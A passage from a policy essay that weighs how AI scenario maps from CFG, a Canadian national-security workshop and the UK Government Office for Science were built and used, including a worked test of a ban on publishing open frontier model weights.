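The April 2025 cutoff is a good defence of such details, since CFG warned that one or two months of developments could change the expected path substantially. The cutoff is a weaker defence of the exclusion rules, because people may keep using them long afterwards. CFG limited its rule about a front-runner to conditions "at the moment" but set no such limit on the rules about alignment and rivalry. Even if those rules were sensible in 2025, anyone who uses them in late 2026 has to check whether the reasons for them still hold.

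CFG also describes its scenarios as "not predictive". This is a fair answer to the complaint that a particular story didn't come true, but it doesn't cover combinations that CFG removed as implausible. Suppose CFG gave a lasting rivalry without automated research a 5 percent chance, and another analyst gave it 30 percent. If it happened, the evidence would favour the other analyst by six to one. CFG's estimate could still have been reasonable, since events with a 5 percent chance sometimes happen, but the rule for removing implausible combinations would have excluded the future that occurred.

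CFG removed other combinations as less relevant without saying they couldn't happen, so it would not be wrong just because one occurred. It would be wrong if policymakers in that future faced important decisions that the rest of the map hadn't prepared them for. This is why the response to the 2026 incidents is better evidence against the alignment rule than the world's current place on the map is.

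Reaching 2032 with neither a scalable alignment method nor an AI capable of tripling the pace of research would directly test that rule. That may never happen. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress at Anthropic, and McCandlish reports its view that development could, by default, accelerate further. The world could then return to CFG's map because AI research became fast enough, with alignment still unsolved.

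## What have these maps contributed to AI strategy and risk analysis?

A map of AI futures can be useful even if none of its scenarios comes true. It might draw attention to a neglected future, help a policy team test a plan, help officials decide what to watch for, or change a decision. There are examples of the first three. It is much harder to show that a map has changed a decision, because most accounts of how people use these maps come from their makers.

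### Did combining parameters reveal a neglected future?

The Kilian map's best candidate for a contribution to risk analysis is its Shadow Intelligent Networks scenario, in which general intelligence emerges from many communicating machines. This differs from the usual scenario of one superintelligent AI, and a regulator who inspected only the strongest models would miss the danger.

But the idea came from Drexler's earlier proposal about AI services, not from combining parameters, and the rest of the scenario largely overlaps with Accelerating Change. An essay about Drexler's proposal could have drawn readers' attention to the same future.

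Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a better example, a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials.

The scenarios combined three parameters: how far AI advances by 2030 (five values, from a stall to superintelligence), whether people can control it (yes or no), and how many developers are at the frontier (many, few or one). These give 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 configurations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota did not reject any of them as impossible. They chose five scenarios and explained their choices. For example, they preferred extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. They thought superintelligence that people can control was highly unlikely,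 but included it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

In one of the five scenarios, a single developer controls superintelligence. Participants discussed American and Chinese versions of it separately, and some called the Chinese one "the worst thing that could possibly happen". CFG's rule about front-runners excludes this future unless there is a multilateral agreement, so the field with three parameters included an important possibility that the field with nine left out. The combinations only partly explain why it was included, because nationality was not one of the three parameters. The organisers added it when they filled in the details of the single-developer scenario.

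### Is governance too slow in every scenario?

In *The closing window for AI governance*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations concludes from its scenarios that governments are too slow for AI "regardless of specific AI capabilities assumed". Laws take years to pass, and the EU's AI Act took more than three. The Act will also be hard to amend, and it leaves out many of the problems in the scenarios, such as job losses and the concentration of power.

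AI changes much faster. CFG cites estimates that the computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold a year while algorithms become about three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 12 to 15 times a year. At the lower rate, the gain over three years would be more than 1,700 times (12³). AI that helps with research could speed this up further. CFG argues that existing systems can transform work, education and politics even without new breakthroughs. It therefore recommends more technical experts throughout government, quicker ways to revise rules, and scenario exercises with specific numerical projections.

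The stories only partly support this argument. It fits Decentralised Mayhem, where governments ban the publication of powerful models after uncensored copies have already spread online. But in A Bright Winter, according to the Centre for Future Generations, the slower pace gives most people time to adapt, and new international protocols help to secure the supply of biological materials. In Silicon Blackmail, the American president acts quickly by executive order, and the European Commission responds with surprise audits and steeper penalties. The EU's problem there is its dependence on American companies. In Licensed Utopia, countries negotiate a treaty within about a year and then review its limit on AI capability annually, although they start only after an AI goes rogue.

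Even if governments had been too slow in every scenario, this would be weak evidence about the real future, because CFG looked for parameters that would alter major decisions and scenarios that would provoke thought. A future in which existing institutions cope reasonably well gives policymakers little to decide, so CFG was unlikely to choose it. The facts about the AI Act and the growth of computing power support the argument better, and they don't depend on the scenarios.

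The British set has a clearer example of a conclusion that follows from the method. One of the Government Office for Science's key findings is that AI capabilities and adoption will both continue to increase. Every scenario had to show this, because even a score of 1 on the office's scales means AI substantially better than today's for capability and widespread use for adoption. The office says that its findings are not predictions and that they also draw on research and expert advice. They cannot all come from the scenarios alone, because the finding that the frontier market will probably remain highly concentrated conflicts with the Open Frontier scenario.

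The Canadian workshop included a future in which AI barely improves. Participants still expected serious disruption, and one said that adoption alone would "entirely change the national security landscape". This seems to confirm CFG's view that existing AI is disruptive enough, but the scenario assumed that people would adopt AI widely. In the British Slow Burn scenario, where organisations limit what AI may do by itself, AI improves more than in the Canadian stall but affects the economy much less. A scenario that combined a stall with slow adoption would test CFG's view more fairly, but neither set contains one.

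Agreement between the maps is also less impressive than it looks, because the people who make them read and advise one another. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite scenarios from both the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) and the OECD, whose foresight team Cass-Beggs used to lead. CFG researchers recommend the OECD's governance scenarios. Hamish Hobbs, the first author of the OECD's capability scenarios, was one of the outside experts for the 2026 British set.

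### How do British departments use the scenarios?

The Government Office for Science asks officials to consider how they would meet their objectives in each scenario, what they would measure to see which one was approaching, and where their plan would fail. It also asks them which scenario is best for the UK, how people elsewhere would see it, and whether their proposal makes any scenario more likely.

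It then recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to the steps needed now, separating what the UK controls from what it can only influence. In stress testing, they test a proposed policy against all five scenarios and look for actions that help in more than one. In the third, they imagine a shock, such as the government and AI companies agreeing on safety checks that then fail because nobody can test a general system across all its uses.

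By the office's own account, departments across government have used its scenarios widely. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports the launch and repeats the guidance but gives no example of a department that has followed it.

The office does describe one case in detail. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would become highly capable and asked how the health system would deploy, govern and benefit from it. It chose three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It examined the effects on patients, staff, social care and fairness, interviewed clinicians, regulators and others, and revised the scenarios in response.

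This is real use of the scenarios, and asking the same questions of each one made them easier to compare. But the department left out both futures in which progress slows, so it couldn't test what would happen if hospitals reorganised around AI that turned out to be less capable than expected. It also left out Open Frontier, the scenario in which cheap open models make countries like the UK less dependent on American companies, although one of the department's main questions was whether the UK should build its own AI or buy it and risk being locked in to a supplier.

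The department had a reason to omit that scenario, since AI is less capable in it. The department needed a future with both highly capable AI and open models. The 2023 set had one, Unpredictable Advanced AI, but the office merged it into Take-Off, where developers have stopped releasing open models. With a table of possible combinations, the department could have restored Unpredictable Advanced AI.

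The case study describes how the department built its scenarios but doesn't name a policy that changed because of them. The scenarios may still have influenced policy. Officials may not want to publish a weakness they found in their own plans, and a stress test that confirms an existing plan leaves little evidence of its influence. A department could produce better evidence by writing down its plan before the exercise and comparing it with the plan afterwards. An audit or parliamentary inquiry that traced a spending decision back to a scenario would be even stronger evidence.

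The Canadian report is also inconclusive. A central government office helped run the workshop, which shows official interest, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their findings preliminary and hope to start a discussion. They sort policies into "no regrets" actions, which help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which prevent the worst outcome in one scenario. Some of the bets conflict. If AI stalls, governments should remove regulatory barriers to adoption, but if it comes close to human level, they may need international limits on how much work and decision-making they automate.

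Such a conflict is a good reason to run the exercise, because it shows officials which decisions depend on the future they expect. But Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that governments may need to start on both kinds of policy as soon as possible, given the stakes. That makes the sorting less useful, because a government with a limited budget can no longer use it to decide what to leave until later.

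### Testing a ban on open frontier models

This example shows what the CFG scenarios can add to a decision, and how much the result depends on which futures are in the set. Suppose the United States, the EU and China all ban developers from publishing the weights of models above CFG's threshold of 10^27 operations from the start of 2027. The effects below are estimates based on the stories.

| Scenario | Role of open models in the story | Likely effect of the ban |
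|---|---|---|
| Plateau | In one ending they keep prices low. In the other, hackers use a modified open model to attack companies and local governments | Prevents the attacks, but could reduce competition in the better ending |
| Big AI | They give customers an alternative to a few American companies | Strengthens those companies, especially in Europe |
| Diplomacy | The worst incident involves a closed model, Nova | Does nothing about Nova, but makes it harder for terrorists to get powerful models |
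| Arms Race | Governments keep their best models secret, and China steals American weights | Makes little difference |
| Take-off | Terrorists use an open Chinese model to help create a virus | Prevents the attack if China enforces the ban |

The ban helps a lot in Take-off and in one ending of Plateau, but does harm in Big AI. An official who cares most about avoiding disasters would probably support it, since a deliberate epidemic is far worse than an uncompetitive market.

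The stories also suggest how to design the ban. It would need to come early, because nobody can recall weights that are already online. In Decentralised Mayhem, governments pass a similar law in 2028, months after the damage begins. China's participation matters too, because an American and European ban would not have stopped the release in Take-off. Supporters might overlook that a ban would also make safety research harder for outsiders. In Unstable Pause, an agreement against releasing more capable models leaves universities and foreign safety institutes without access to the systems they are trying to make safe. A ban on open weights would cause a milder form of this problem, since outsiders could still use the models but not inspect them.

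CFG left out a future in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. In that future, companies use AI to fix their software before criminals can attack it, and laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA. Hospitals run open models on their own computers, so no supplier can threaten to cut them off. The ban would sacrifice all of these benefits without preventing a disaster.

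Whether this changes the verdict depends on how likely large-scale misuse is. Assuming the ban works, it is worthwhile when the chance of such misuse without a ban, multiplied by the harm it would cause, is greater than the benefits of openness lost under the ban.

In the map CFG meant to publish, powerful open weights always come with large-scale misuse, so *p*, the chance of misuse, is effectively 1. The ban is then justified whenever misuse would do more harm than openness does good. Once the benign future is included, *p* could be much lower. If the harm were 20 times the benefits, the ban would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 5 percent, so an official who put it at 2 percent would drop the ban. The five scenarios alone don't show that the decision depends on *p*.

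The extra future also suggests other policies. It differs from Decentralised Mayhem mainly in how well people defend themselves. In Decentralised Mayhem, the developer urges everyone to improve their cybersecurity, but few listen, and small companies suffer most. A government could pay for better defences, or require developers to give security teams a few months with a model before publishing it.

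The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) similarly advises governments to adopt defences that adapt to new threats "rather than just controlling access". If that advice worked, the result would be powerful open models with little misuse, a future that CFG deliberately left off its map.

### What should officials watch for?

Scenarios can also suggest early warning signs, but a sign is useful only if it appears early and differs between futures. AI capability, the most obvious measure, may not meet either condition. In the two British scenarios where progress slows, the slowdown comes after 2028. In Take-Off, AI starts to outperform experts at virtually every cognitive task in 2029. Until then, an official who tracked only capability might struggle to tell these futures apart.

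The gap between open and closed models could be more informative. According to the Government Office for Science, it narrows significantly in Open Frontier, while open models are about 18 months behind in Transformation Economy. A department about to sign a long contract with an AI supplier could track this gap now. If it is shrinking, a shorter contract may be wiser.

CFG's thresholds are more precise, but most were hard to judge in late 2026, and they don't specify what a government should do once one is crossed. Participants in the Canadian workshop asked for international monitoring with "concrete metrics and response triggers". A government that adopted a trigger would commit in advance to a particular action, such as holding emergency talks with other countries once AI can do a given share of AI research.

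Even good measurements leave some uncertainty. Cass-Beggs and da Mota treated a plateau and continued fast progress as more or less interchangeable, because people living through a plateau couldn't be sure it would last. A government that saw progress slow would still need a plan for a sudden breakthrough.

### Do the maps look more complete than they are?

Critics can object that these maps make an analyst's assumptions look like the result of an exhaustive search. The team chose the parameters, set the thresholds and decided which combinations were worth a story, but a minister who hears that it started with 512 configurations, or 15 million, will probably think it considered every possibility. Readers of a single essay about the future, by contrast, know that it is one person's opinion.

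The way the maps are described can make this worse. Kilian and colleagues, for example, claim to cover every plausible future. Cass-Beggs and da Mota make the more modest claim that their five capability trajectories aim to cover the main possibilities, but even this could reassure readers too much. The Government Office for Science is more careful and says its scenarios are not exhaustive.

Defenders can reply that published rules make assumptions easier to challenge. CFG printed its four rules, so anyone can find their flaws, such as the exclusion of a Chinese front-runner. An essay that never mentioned a Chinese lead would give readers no rule to dispute. The Canadian report goes further by showing all 30 combinations in a table, with question marks for those that no scenario covers. It also lists variables that the scenarios leave out, such as public attitudes and the balance between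 attack and defence in cybersecurity, and invites readers to try different values.

This is a good reply where the rules are public. It doesn't help with the 19 combinations that British officials rejected in 2023 without listing them. It is also weaker for missing parameters, because readers can dispute a published rule but have to notice an omission on their own, unless the analysts list what they left out.

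Publication helps only if somebody checks what is published, and the mistake in CFG's open-weights rule still appeared in print after experts had reviewed the stories. A team that wants its assumptions tested should give reviewers the list of excluded combinations before the stories, since reading those first might persuade them that nothing is missing.
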